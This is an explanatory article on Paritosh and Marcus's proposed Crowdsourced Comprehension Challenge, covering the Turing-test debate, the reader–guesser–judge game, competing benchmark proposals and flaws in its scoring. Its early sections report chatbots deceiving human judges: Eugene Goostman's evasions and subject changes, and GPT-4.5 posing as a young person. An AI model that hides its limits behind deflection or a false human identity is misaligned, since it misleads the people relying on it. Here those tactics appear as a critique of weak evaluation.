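# Paritosh and Marcus's Crowdsourced Comprehension Challenge

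## Why Marcus wanted to replace the Turing test

The Crowdsourced Comprehension Challenge, or C3, is a proposed test of whether a machine understands what it reads, watches or hears. Praveen Paritosh, a research scientist at Google, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, described it in 2016 in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*. A program taking the test would answer questions about a "document", which could be a story, a news article, a film, a podcast or a photograph. The questions would be crowdsourced from many independent people, who would produce them by playing a three-person game. Paritosh had already designed the systems that people and machines used together to curate two large databases of facts, Freebase and the Google Knowledge Graph. The idea of testing comprehension came from Marcus, who proposed it in June 2014 as a replacement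 for the Turing test.

### The Turing test and Eugene Goostman

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to avoid the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, programs would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

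On 6 and 7 June 2014 the University of Reading staged a version of the Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Each of thirty judges held five sessions of five minutes, chatting in each with a human and one of five chatbots side by side on a screen. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, was paired with every judge once, and ten judges failed to identify it as a machine. The next day the university's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time, because the chatbot had deceived 33 per cent of the judges and the pass mark was taken to be 30 per cent.

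Some of the ten judges may not have been convinced that they had met a boy. Warwick and Shah (2015), who organised the test, explain in *Can machines think?* that judges could also answer "unsure" on the score sheet, and their count includes every judge who did not call Eugene a machine.

Much of Eugene's success came from the choice of character. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, but nobody finds it odd that he doesn't know everything. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, tried a version of the program online and published the result as *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*. He began by asking which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. Eugene replied that it couldn't "make a choice right now", that it should think it out later, and that it had forgotten to ask where Aaronson was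 from.

Answering Aaronson's question correctly takes a little knowledge of the world, and a wrong answer would have exposed the program at once. Its reply avoided the question, used up a turn, gave the interrogator something to answer, and was plausible for a distracted teenager. Aaronson was looking for such evasions and was not fooled, but they sometimes worked at the Royal Society. One judge there, an actress and writer, asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. It refused to answer "such a provocative question" and soon asked about her job. She told it, never returned to breakfast in the six messages she sent before time ran out, and did not mark Eugene as a machine.

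Judges who knew how chatbots tend to answer had an easier time. Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the thirty judges, recalled in Communications of the ACM that he found one hidden party a "piece of cake" to judge because it answered a question about its favourite memory with "I favor complete impartiality."

Marcus thought the episode revealed something about people and very little about machines. In the New Yorker, he cited a 2012 postmortem that listed the program's "ploys": change the subject, ask a question, throw in some humour. He reprinted the passage in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025). He argued that once a judge understands how such a system works, the deflection becomes obvious and even irritating. In a radio interview that week, NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed that the contest was "kind of a gullibility test".

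The computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had made a more searching criticism of the Turing test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), before Goostman was known outside the field. They pointed out that Turing's rules force even a truly intelligent machine to deceive, because it must invent a false identity or lose if the interrogator asks about its height or its parents. They also thought that conversation was too forgiving, since people accept puns, outbursts and clever asides in place of answers, which lets a weak program hide its limits. Two interrogators reading the same transcript, they argued, might well disagree about the verdict.

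### A program that could follow "Breaking Bad"

Marcus's New Yorker piece, "What Comes After the Turing Test?", appeared on 9 June 2014, two days after the event in London. Its central proposal was that researchers should build a program that can watch any television programme or YouTube video and answer questions about it. Marcus called this the comprehension challenge. His sample questions were why Russia had invaded Crimea, for a news report, and why Walter White had considered "taking a hit out on" Jesse. He quoted the proposal three years later in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*.

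White and Jesse are the main characters of "Breaking Bad", an American drama series about a chemistry teacher who goes into the drug trade with a former pupil. Marcus told NPR that a program following an episode would have to build up ideas over time about what each character does, what motivates them and where the conflict lies. To answer his question about why White considered a hit on Jesse, the program has to recognise both men from one scene to the next, by face and voice. It has to know that a hit is a paid killing, and to separate what White does from what he only thinks of doing. Explaining his motive also requires working out what he believes Jesse might do and what he himself stands to lose, which characters in a drama seldom state outright. A joke or a counter-question would not help the program, because the questioner can check its reply against what happened on the screen.

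Fans and critics write up every episode of a popular series, so a program could find answers in a recap without understanding the video. Marcus anticipated this problem and told Vice that the test should use films or books "that haven't already been summarized on the web". Paritosh and Marcus kept this condition in 2016. Their example is a spy thriller so new that no study notes exist, with questions ranging from who leaked the secrets to whether the CIA director was good or evil.

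### Did Goostman pass Turing's test at all?

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had written about chatbot contests since the 1990s, denied Reading's claim that Goostman had passed the Turing test. By his standard, a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at identifying it in a conversation on any topic. Two thirds of the judges had identified Goostman correctly after only five minutes. The figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from Turing's forecast, which describes something much easier than the test itself. On this view, Goostman's success is little evidence of how a program would do in an unrestricted test.

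Aaronson read Turing in the same way. He added that the sample dialogue in Turing's paper, about Mr Pickwick and Christmas, is on a far higher level than anything a chatbot had managed. Warwick and Shah disagreed. They granted that longer conversations might make a stronger test, but held that a Turing test lasts five minutes because Turing said so, and that a machine passes if more than 30 per cent of identifications are wrong. Turing's wording favours Shieber. The sentence that gives these figures opens with "I believe that in about fifty years' time", which introduces a prediction rather than a rule, and recent work such as *Who are you?* (2026) also treats it as a prediction.

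Marcus agreed with Shieber, and called the 30 per cent pass mark the product of a "foolish reading" of Turing's essay. But that makes Goostman rather weak evidence against the test Turing had in mind. Marcus thought the judges would soon have found the program out if they had been given more time. Paritosh and Marcus concede that the classic Turing test could, in principle, show whether a machine follows a complex narrative, since an interrogator is free to ask about one. They object to the test as people run it, in contests a few minutes long where evasion is the best strategy. Only the complaint about forced deception applies however long the conversation lasts.

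In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the three-party game with the language models behind today's chatbots. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Marcus noted that the persona was a slangy, introverted young person, and that without one ChatGPT did worse than ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from 1965. He considered the persona the same trick Goostman had used. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) renews the defence of Turing, arguing that success in restricted online chats shows only that a program can do well at a very simple version of the test. However, some models still passed, by a narrower margin, when *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) replicated the experiment with games of 15 minutes instead of five.

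### From one test to several

Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, read Marcus's proposal in his magazine column and suggested that the two of them create the new test. They brought in Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who then headed the field's other big association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

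At first the three looked for a single successor to Turing's test. They soon dropped that idea because, as Marcus put it in Scientific American, no single test measures intelligence, just as none measures athletic prowess. Another reason was that a program would find it harder to win by deception on several different tests than on one, whose rules anyone could study for loopholes. They therefore planned a contest with several events, the Turing Championships.

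On 25 January 2015 some 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, during the AAAI's annual conference, to discuss what the events should be. They included linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists as well as computer scientists. According to Nautilus, they agreed unanimously that different kinds of intelligence need different tests. Before the meeting, the organisers told Jia You (2015) of Science that they wanted to narrow the proposals down to three to five competitions and hold trial runs by early 2016. Veloso said it wouldn't happen unless they moved fast.

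Marcus later described four events. The comprehension challenge would test whether machines understand images, video, audio and text. Charles Ortiz of the speech-recognition company Nuance proposed a construction challenge, in which a robot would follow instructions to build things from a pile of parts and then explain what it had done. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence wanted machines to sit the same standardised science exams as schoolchildren. The fourth event, the Winograd Schema Challenge, was the furthest along, and Nuance offered a $25,000 prize for it. Other researchers brought more ideas to Austin. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford proposed that machines tell the story behind a picture, for instance that a coffee mug is half empty because somebody drank from it, and Barbara Grosz of Harvard wanted machines to work in teams with people.

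A Winograd schema, named after the AI pioneer Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. The standard example begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is obviously the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader gets the answer from knowing that an object doesn't fit in a space smaller than itself.

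The format deals with the faults that Levesque and colleagues had found in the Turing test. The machine has to pick one of two answers, so it cannot change the subject. It does not have to pretend to be anybody, and marking the test requires no expert judge. The swapped word is meant to block another kind of shortcut. "Big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, so Levesque and colleagues expected statistics about which words occur together to be of little use. For the same reason, they warned against sentences such as one in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Since only the women could be pregnant and only the pills carcinogenic, a program could get both versions right while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

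AI Magazine published the proposals in spring 2016, in a special issue of thirteen articles, most of which came from the Austin workshop. In their editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) presented the proposals as a starting point and asked other researchers to help refine them. Shieber contributed an article on why the Turing test fails as the basis for a prize, so his defence of Turing's criterion did not extend to competitions based on it.

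In the same issue, Paritosh and Marcus call the Winograd schema "comprehension in a microcosm", a one-sentence story with one question. The comprehension challenge was meant to extend this to a whole film or novel, which requires someone to write many questions and decide which are fair. Marcus's column had given two examples. Paritosh had brought to the Austin workshop a method that set people who had the document against people who were guessing at its contents, and he and Marcus turned it into a three-player game in their 2016 article.

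## How the game turns people's questions into a test

Before collecting questions about a whole film or novel, Paritosh and Marcus had to decide what someone who understood it should be able to answer. They start from psychological research on reading and describe comprehension as identifying the meaning of a text "as a connected whole". Readers build this whole by connecting parts of the text with one another and with what they already know. Some connections are referential, such as realising that "the colonel" in chapter 12 is the man who bought an umbrella in chapter 1. Others are causal or logical, as when a character lies in one scene because of a threat in an earlier one. Writers leave many of these connections unstated, and readers often need common sense or cultural knowledge to supply them.

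Comprehension involves many separate skills. In 1944, F. B. Davis, whose work Paritosh and Marcus cite, distinguished nine of them in reading tests, including choosing the right meaning of a word for its context, following how a passage is organised, recognising its tone and inferring the writer's purpose. Later research on human readers also found no single scale of comprehension. A program could therefore be good at one of these skills and very bad at another, and a test of the first would not reveal the weakness.

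Paritosh and Marcus therefore set what they call a coverage goal, under which a test should include every question and answer that people would expect others to "reasonably learn or infer" from the document. For their example of a just-published spy thriller, the questions include where the protagonist lived, why the protagonist flew to Moscow, what the enemy planned to do with the secrets and how the story makes its reader feel. A single sentence might state where the protagonist lived, but a reader might have to combine an order in one chapter with a grudge in another to explain the flight. The book need not mention the reader's feelings.

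Christopher Burges of Microsoft Research had already suggested a similar standard in *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text* (2013). Under his definition, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about the passage that a majority of native speakers can answer correctly. Both definitions rely on something researchers can find out by asking people, which avoids arguments about what understanding really is. But a test needs a list of questions, and Burges's definition gives no way of finding them. Paritosh and Marcus use the game to find them.

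### What was wrong with existing tests

The tests available in 2016 covered only small parts of this range. An annual competition called TREC had asked programs isolated factual questions, such as how many calories are in a Big Mac. Another competition, on textual entailment, asked whether one fragment of text follows from another. School examinations use longer passages, but they leave out questions that everybody gets right, because those don't separate strong readers from weak ones. A machine might well fail those questions. Ernest Davis, one of the inventors of the Winograd Schema Challenge, had written science questions of this obvious kind, such as whether you can fold a watermelon. But both his questions and Winograd schemas need experts to write them, so they are hard to produce in large numbers.

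Crowdsourcing is much faster. It had already produced ImageNet, a database of 14 million images that drove progress in computer vision, and MCTest, a reading test. To build MCTest, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $2.50 each to write a short story for young children and four multiple-choice questions about it. The software rejected any word outside a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know. At least two of the four questions had to require information from more than one sentence, so that a program could not answer them all by matching words.

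In one of the stories, a turtle called James goes to a grocery store and pulls all the pudding off the shelves. One question is what he pulled off the shelves, and the choices are pudding, fries, food and splinters. A reader can answer this without following the story, by finding the sentence that shares the question's words. A simple word-matching program got about 58 per cent of the questions right on the larger part of MCTest, where guessing would get 25 per cent.

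Paritosh and Marcus thought MCTest was promising, but objected that its curation was not entirely transparent and would not carry over to other kinds of document. The first objection is a little unfair, because Richardson and colleagues describe their curation in detail. They corrected the first 160 stories by hand and released them both before and after correction. For the next 500, they had ten other workers take and rate each test, then inspected only the stories and questions that had done badly, which took one person one day. But they could not say why a worker had chosen a particular four questions over all the others, and no later step required anyone to look for what those four had missed. Paritosh and Marcus wanted a procedure that gives the players a reason to keep looking.

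### The rules of the game

Paritosh and Marcus called their game the Iterative Crowdsourcing Comprehension Game, or ICCG. They credit part of the idea to Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had turned labelling pictures into an online game. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes this ESP game, in which two strangers see the same picture and score when both type the same word. They cannot communicate and have nothing in common except the picture, so the easiest way to agree is to name something in it, and a word they agree on is probably a good label. In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels, and 33 of them played more than a thousand games each.

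In the ESP game, the first words that pairs agree on for a picture tend to be general, such as "man". To get more specific words, the game bars players from using those that earlier pairs agreed on for the same picture. When pairs keep passing on a picture because they can't agree on anything new, the software retires it. Paritosh and Marcus likewise needed to push players towards new material and to tell when it had run out. They did both by adding a player who cannot see the document.

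A run of the game starts with three people from the norming population, the group whose understanding sets the standard. The game randomly assigns them the roles of reader, guesser and judge. Only the reader and the judge see the document. The three players should not know each other. They use random screen names that change every round, and they can communicate only through the moves of the game.

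Each round begins with another random draw to decide whether the reader or the guesser asks a question. Both then answer it independently. The judge sees the question and both answers, without the players' names, and picks the answer that seems to come from the reader. If the judge is right, the judge and the reader each get one point. Otherwise, the guesser gets one point. The question and answers then go up on the whiteboard for all three to see.

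Since the judge has the document and scores only by being right, both other players do best to give the answer the document supports. Evasive jokes worked well for Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society, but in this game they would suggest that the player had not read the story.

The guesser starts at a great disadvantage and can catch up fastest by asking broad questions that begin with who, what, where, when, why or how. Paritosh and Marcus compare this with the parlour game Twenty Questions, where a player trying to identify an object can rule out a great deal at once by asking whether it is bigger than a breadbox. The guesser must also answer the question and will probably get it wrong, but the reader's answer then appears on the whiteboard, and the guesser can use it in every later round.

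The reader earns nothing for a question that the guesser can answer from general knowledge or work out from the whiteboard. In the spy thriller, asking whether the CIA keeps secrets would be pointless, as would asking whether the protagonist ever visited Russia once the whiteboard shows that the protagonist flew to Moscow. The reader has to ask about something else, perhaps a minor character or the motive for a betrayal, and each answer leaves less of the document to ask about.

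The guesser is thus a stricter check than a list of barred words. *Rethinking the ESP Game* points out that even with such lists, players drift towards obvious labels, which a program can often predict from the labels a picture already has. It describes a program that plays this way without looking at the picture. In Paritosh and Marcus's game, the guesser is a person who similarly tries to answer questions about a story without reading it. If the guesser fails on a question, the answer probably does depend on having read the story.

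At first the judge can easily recognise the reader. This becomes harder as the whiteboard fills up, and the game ends when new questions no longer help the judge tell the two players apart. At that point the judge, choosing between two answers, is right only about half the time. Paritosh and Marcus infer that the whiteboard is by then comprehensive, since somebody who has read only the whiteboard understands the document about as well as somebody who has read the document. The number of questions depends on how much there is to ask, so a six-word story should need far fewer than a novel.

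### A game about baby shoes

Paritosh and Marcus illustrate the game with the story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which people often attribute to Ernest Hemingway. Their example whiteboard shows six rounds, in which the judge and the other two players all answer each question.

| Question | Answers from the three players |
|---|---|
| Is it a happy story? | No, no, yes |
| What's for sale? | Shoes, shoes, jewelry |
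| Who were the shoes for? | A baby, nobody, protagonist |
| How many characters are in the story? | One, one, one |
| What's happening to the shoes? | Being sold, being sold, being bought |
| When were the shoes worn? | Never, never, once |

The guesser first asks whether the story is happy, and answers "yes". The reader answers "no". The judge, who has the story, sees that "no" is right and so identifies the reader. The guesser loses the round but learns that the story is sad, which will help with every later question about its mood or ending.

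Someone who knows only that something is for sale might sensibly answer "Jewelry", but that answer is wrong and easy to spot. The correct answer then appears on the whiteboard, so the same player will not make that mistake again. Questions can also give away information, since anyone who reads "Who were the shoes for?" learns that the story contains shoes, even if nobody has mentioned them before.

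Everybody gives the same answer to the question about the number of characters, so the judge has no basis for a decision. "One" is an easy guess for a very short story, and a reader who wants to stand out would do better to ask something else. The guesser wins only one point over the six rounds. Another round is scored "Reader +0", presumably because the reader asked something the guesser could already answer.

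By the end of the example, "being sold", "a baby", "shoes" and "never" are on the whiteboard, and the guesser can use them to reconstruct the story almost word for word. No one has yet asked why the shoes were never worn.

### From many whiteboards to one test

Three other people would produce a different whiteboard for the same story. They would notice different things, and the order of the questions also matters, because an early question can make a later one too easy to be worth asking. Paritosh and Marcus would therefore repeat the game many times with the same document and pool the results.

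The pool would contain many duplicates, since one group might ask who the shoes were for and another who was supposed to wear them. It would also contain vague questions and some bad answers. Paritosh and Marcus would have crowd workers clean up the pool too, and they suggest a method called Find-Fix-Verify, which was developed for editing documents. One set of workers finds the passages that need work, a second suggests improvements, and a third throws out the bad suggestions. Dividing the job this way limits the damage one careless person can do. C3 is the collection of questions about the document that remains after merging and filtering, with answers that people have checked.

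The difficulty of the test depends on who played. If the players are second graders, the questions will cover what seven- and eight-year-olds take from a story. If they are doctors reading a medical article, most adults would fail the test. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the labels for their pictures to depend on the players too. Most players shown a photograph of a professor would type "man" or "person", but students at his university might type his name. On this view, full comprehension of a document can only mean the comprehension that a particular group of people would reach.

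Organisers could also limit the questions to science or to social understanding, and ask for free-form, multiple-choice or yes-or-no answers. Paritosh and Marcus imagined separate tracks for audio, video, still images and images with captions, each with both fiction and nonfiction. They hoped these variations would produce a series of harder and harder tests that researchers could use to measure a program's progress.

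A program would receive the same document as the reader and answer the finished list of questions, without having to play the game. It would not have to deceive a judge or pretend to be human, so the test would avoid the fault that Levesque and colleagues had found in Turing's rules.

### What the proposal leaves open

Paritosh and Marcus called C3 "a starting point for further discussion" and reported no trial of the game. The baby-shoes whiteboard is an illustration, and a very short story is the easiest possible case. Nobody yet knew how many rounds a novel would take, or whether people would enjoy the game enough to finish. Paritosh and Marcus said the ideas still needed to be implemented and validated, and listed better player incentives as an important area for future work.

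Paritosh and Marcus also set no pass mark. The players' answers would give organisers some figures for human performance, but a program could be required to match the average member of the norming population, match the best one, or answer a fixed share of the questions correctly.

How to mark the answers is a bigger gap. According to Marcus and colleagues, the questions would be open-ended, and people can answer such questions correctly in many different words. Asked why the protagonist flew to Moscow, one reader might write "to find the leak" and another a paragraph about an old debt, and both could be right. In a note, Paritosh and Marcus suggest collecting the judge's answer as well, so that the test would accept both "shoes" and "baby shoes", but they give no method for marking longer answers.

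Multiple-choice questions would be trivial to mark, and Paritosh and Marcus cite a study in which crowd workers wrote them from discussions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. But a program that picks from a list never has to produce its own explanation. Under Burges's rule, which would work for free answers, an answer counts if native speakers would agree that it answers the question and contains nothing irrelevant. People would have to read every answer from every program, though, whereas MCTest needs no human markers.

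In his own paper for the 2015 Austin workshop, "Comprehensive Comprehension", Paritosh explored a version with groups of readers and guessers instead of one of each. With only one of each, a lucky answer from the guesser or a careless one from the reader can make a good question look useless. Groups would let organisers count how many readers agree on an answer and how many guessers guess it without the document. A question that nearly all the readers and hardly any of the guessers get right would clearly belong in the test. However, each question would take up many more people's time.

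## Would the game produce a good test of comprehension?

Even with willing players and a fair way to mark the answers, C3 could only be as good as the questions on its whiteboards. Researchers disagreed about who should choose them. Paritosh and Marcus trusted ordinary people to do it, since they defined comprehension by what people expect of one another. Every test has a curator who picks the questions and their wording, and Paritosh and Marcus complained that this role often goes unacknowledged. If a curator cares about plot and not about mood, the score will reflect that preference. In C3, no one person chooses the questions. The rules work equally well for a podcast, a photograph or a medical article.

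Other contributors to the 2016 special issue wanted experts, school examiners or software to do the job.

### Experts, examiners or software

Ernest Davis argued that experts should write the questions, because someone who knows where programs fail can write questions that test those weaknesses. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Davis (2015) named his tests SQUABU, for "science questions appraising basic understanding". One version was for ten-year-olds and another for people who had finished high-school physics. A typical question is where Ed was born, if his father was in Boston and his mother was in Los Angeles at the time. Another is whether George can drink milk with a little bleach in it if he is careful not to swallow the bleach. People rarely write down the facts needed to answer such questions, so a program in 2015 could not look them up.

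Davis conceded that letting AI researchers write their own tests might put "the foxes in charge of the chicken coops", but expected exams designed for people to distort the results more. Experts' questions also go out of date, so they have to keep writing new ones. Davis guessed that within ten years programs might be able to work out whether the horses of a farmer who died 200 years ago are still alive, and today's language models routinely handle such questions. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists 20 handmade mathematics problems for three versions of ChatGPT, dated July 2025.

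Peter Clark, who had suggested school exams for the Turing Championships, defended them with his colleague Oren Etzioni in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016). They argued that the exams are plentiful, range from easy to hard, and come from people with no stake in any theory of AI. They also answered Davis's objection that exams leave out what everybody knows. In one fourth-grade question, a student feels smooth objects in a bag without looking, and the test-taker must pick the property the student can most likely identify. Choosing "shape" over "color" requires knowing what hands can detect, which the question doesn't test directly. Clark and Etzioni added that researchers who invent common-sense questions risk testing only their own idea of common sense.

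Their program Aristo then averaged 75 per cent on New York's fourth-grade science questions and 41 per cent on its twelfth-grade questions, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. In *From F to A on the New York Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues later reported that Aristo had mastered the eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. They called this a milestone but "not a full solution to general question answering".

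Adams, Banavar and Campbell, three IBM researchers, wanted to remove people from both the writing and the marking of tests. *I-athlon* (2016) proposes a contest in which software would generate and score a series of events, leaving no human judge to deceive. Crowds of people would take the same tests only to establish human levels of performance. The software could produce a new test for every contest, so memorising old ones would be useless, and it could recreate any test exactly so that others could check a result. Campbell told Scientific American that the approach would also free researchers from relying on human intelligence, with its biases, as a yardstick.

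Their example of a video event shows the drawback of generating and marking tests automatically. The program receives the frames of a video in random order and has to restore the original sequence, which software can mark by counting the frames in the right place. A program might manage this by tracking how objects move from one frame to the next, without understanding why the people on screen do what they do. Marcus's question about Walter White's motives is much harder to generate and mark automatically.

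### A fixed list of what a reader must grasp

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) at the company Elemental Cognition suggested in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test designers decide what a reader needs to know before they write any questions. They were criticizing the many reading tests for which crowd workers had written questions with little guidance, and compared this practice to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard. They do not cite Paritosh and Marcus's article.

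They argued that such workers tend to write simple questions that a program can answer from word cues. Test designers had responded by demanding trickier questions, as MCTest did when it required information from more than one sentence. Dunietz and colleagues objected that hard questions are not necessarily useful. People ask about what interests them and don't think to ask about what seems obvious, even when nobody could follow the story without it.

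Their alternative for short narratives is a "Template of Understanding" with four groups of questions, based on research into what human readers attend to:

- **Spatial:** where people and things are throughout the story, and where events happen.
- **Temporal:** what happens, and in what order.
- **Causal:** how one event or state leads to another.
- **Motivational:** how beliefs, desires and emotions lead characters to act.

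They apply it to a story a few lines long. It is raining, Allie arrives, and Rover the dog runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs right back inside. To explain why Rover ran inside instead of staying where he was, a reader needs to know that he was outside, that rain falls on things outside but not inside, and that most dogs prefer not to get rained on. A person would hardly think to ask about any of these facts. In a small pilot with 12 stories, five annotators gave similar causes for events but divided up their explanations differently.

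Dunietz and colleagues then tested XLNet, a language model close to the best of its time, on two stories from RACE, a collection of reading tests for Chinese school students learning English. In one story, a man tricks a Mr Green into driving him home by pretending to guide him to a hotel. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about the stories, and many of the wrong options reused words from the passage. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways, and also counted how often the model got every wording right.

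| | Single questions | Every wording right |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| Chance | 15% | 4% |
| People (average of two) | 96% | 93% |

Elemental Cognition wrote in a summary that the system answered "just 20% of the questions", but that figure is for the groups of reworded questions.

XLNet had scored almost 82 per cent on RACE's own questions. The drop suggests that a program could do well on a school reading test while missing much of what happened in the stories, which is evidence against relying on exams alone. The evidence is not conclusive, because there were only two stories and part of the drop may come from wrong answers that the researchers designed so that a program that matches words would choose them.

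A year after this result, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021), in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, put many types of question about one passage to GPT-3, which wrote its own answers, and found that accuracy still varied with the type. Language models have since improved so much that XLNet's score is no guide to what they can do today, but the argument about coverage does not depend on the score.

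The template also has gaps. Dunietz and colleagues call it a lower bound, and it leaves out a story's message. The first question in the baby-shoes game, whether the story is happy, does not fit easily into any of the four groups. Experts would have to write another template for photographs or news reports, whereas the game needs only new players.

### What the guesser can filter out

Paritosh and Marcus have a reply to Dunietz and colleagues' complaint about crowd workers. Those workers had little reason to avoid an easy question, but in the game a reader earns nothing from a question that the guesser can answer without the document. This rule matters because programs sometimes do well on reading tests without seeing the passage, as shown in 2018 research by Kaushik and Lipton that Dunietz and colleagues cite. A human guesser should catch many such questions, though a language model knows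 far more than a second grader and may pick up hints in the wording that people miss. Organisers could also have a language model play the guesser and discard any question it answers correctly.

Guessers do not see the document, so they cannot expose questions that a program could answer by matching words in it. Few guessers would come up with the pudding that James the turtle pulled off the shelves in MCTest, for example, so that question would go into C3 even though a program could answer it by matching words. To catch such questions, organisers would need a simple word-matching program with access to the document. Dunietz and colleagues mention three reading tests, DROP, Quoref and QASC, whose makers filtered out questions that an existing program could answer.

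The guesser also keeps out some questions that would be good for machines, such as whether the spy who flew to Moscow was ever in Russia. Davis and Dunietz wanted to test whether machines can draw such obvious consequences from what a text states. Paritosh and Marcus wanted such questions too, but their scoring discourages many of them.

### Which questions win, and when the game stops

Paritosh and Marcus gave no figures for how the scoring would work in practice. The calculations here are not theirs. They assume a simplified judge who always recognises the reader when the guesser is wrong and chooses at random when both answers are right. If the guesser answers correctly with probability *g*, the judge picks the reader with probability 1 − *g*/2.

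If the reader of the spy thriller asks why an agent turned traitor, a guesser who knows the genre says "for money" and might be right 40 per cent of the time, so the reader earns 0.8 points on average. If the reader asks for the agent's hotel room number, the guesser will almost never be right, and the reader earns nearly a full point. The question about the room number scores higher, although the answer hardly matters to the story. It is also safer, because a judge who understood the betrayal differently might reject the reader's honest explanation.

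The guesser has the opposite incentive, since a broad question brings more useful information than one about a room number. The guesser asks about half the questions, so a whiteboard might hold a sound outline of the plot and a lot of trivia. To offset the trivia, organisers could give more weight to questions that come up in more runs of the game, much as Dunietz and colleagues suggest giving more weight to facts that more annotators mention.

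The stopping rule has a worse problem. Paritosh and Marcus do not specify how many rounds to check before deciding that the judge is doing no better than chance. Suppose the organisers look at ten rounds and continue only if the judge was right in at least nine. A judge who picks at random has a probability of 11 in 1,024, or 1.1 per cent, of reaching nine, so the game would rarely continue through luck alone. But a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time passes only about 15 per cent of checks. In the other 85 per cent the game stops, although the guesser, on the simplified model, is still getting two questions in five wrong. Even a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time would fail the check about one time in four.

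Lowering the pass mark to eight helps a little. A guessing judge then passes 5.5 per cent of the time, and a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time passes 38 per cent of the time. The organisers would need about 65 rounds to recognise the 70 per cent judge four times out of five without letting a guessing judge pass more often than under the first rule. The whiteboard would keep filling up during those rounds, so the judge's accuracy would change while they were measuring it. A sounder rule would continue the game until there was good evidence that the judge's accuracy was close to chance, but this would make games much longer.

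Long games tire people, and a bored reader can bring the judge down to chance just as a reader who has run out of material does. For example, a bored reader might ask how many characters the story has and get the same answer from everyone. Organisers could find out whether the reader was bored or had run out of material by bringing in a fresh reader and leaving the old whiteboard on display. If the judge could then pick out the reader again, the first reader had stopped too soon.

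Pooling many runs makes up for some of this. If a question has a one-in-five chance of coming up in any run, ten independent runs will all miss it only 11 per cent of the time, but if the chance is one in fifty, they will all miss it 82 per cent of the time. More runs would eventually catch the rarer question, but they won't help with a question that the scoring discourages every reader from asking.

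### People questioning each other about a hidden text

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) tried out half of the game on a large scale, collecting about 14,000 conversations between pairs of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. One worker, the "student", saw the title of a section of a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph, and asked questions to learn as much as possible about the section. The other, the "teacher", had the whole section and answered with short excerpts from it. The student was in much the same position as the guesser, but there was no judge and the teacher never asked anything.

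The students behaved much as Paritosh and Marcus expected guessers to. They began with general questions, such as one about Daffy Duck's origin, and moved on to specific ones. In a sample of 100 questions, 54 asked for something other than a simple fact, such as what somebody's childhood was like.

Coverage was poor, however. Choi and colleagues divided each section, which averaged only about 400 words, into 12 equal parts and found that most conversations touched on only three to six of them, with the middle getting less attention than the beginning and end. Students can't know what they haven't asked about, which is a good reason to let the reader ask questions as well.

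QuAC conversations averaged about seven questions, even though the pay per question rose as they continued. This is partly because the rules ended a conversation after twelve answers or a third question that the text could not answer, and either partner could leave earlier. One student reasonably asked who led the Norman invasion of Ireland and whether England defeated the Irish armies. The section did not say, and the conversation ended. One question in five had no answer in the text. Nobody in QuAC earned points for covering the whole text, so its gaps in coverage do not prove that the full game would leave similar ones, but they suggest that guessers would use many rounds asking about things the document never mentions.

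*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes QuAC as a test for language models. *Let the LLMs Talk* (2023) had language models play both the student and the teacher. Using models in all three roles of Paritosh and Marcus's game would make long runs cheap and avoid fatigue. But the questions would then show what language models expect of one another, whereas C3 takes its standard from a human norming population.

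### Paritosh's later crowdsourced test

Paritosh returned to crowdsourced tests in 2021 with CATS4ML, a contest to find images that machines had mislabelled in a public collection of some nine million. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, complained that many test collections contain items that are easy to evaluate, such as photographs with an obvious subject. Unlike the guesser, the contestants' opponent was a program and had access to the picture, so the contest is a more direct way of finding what machines get wrong.

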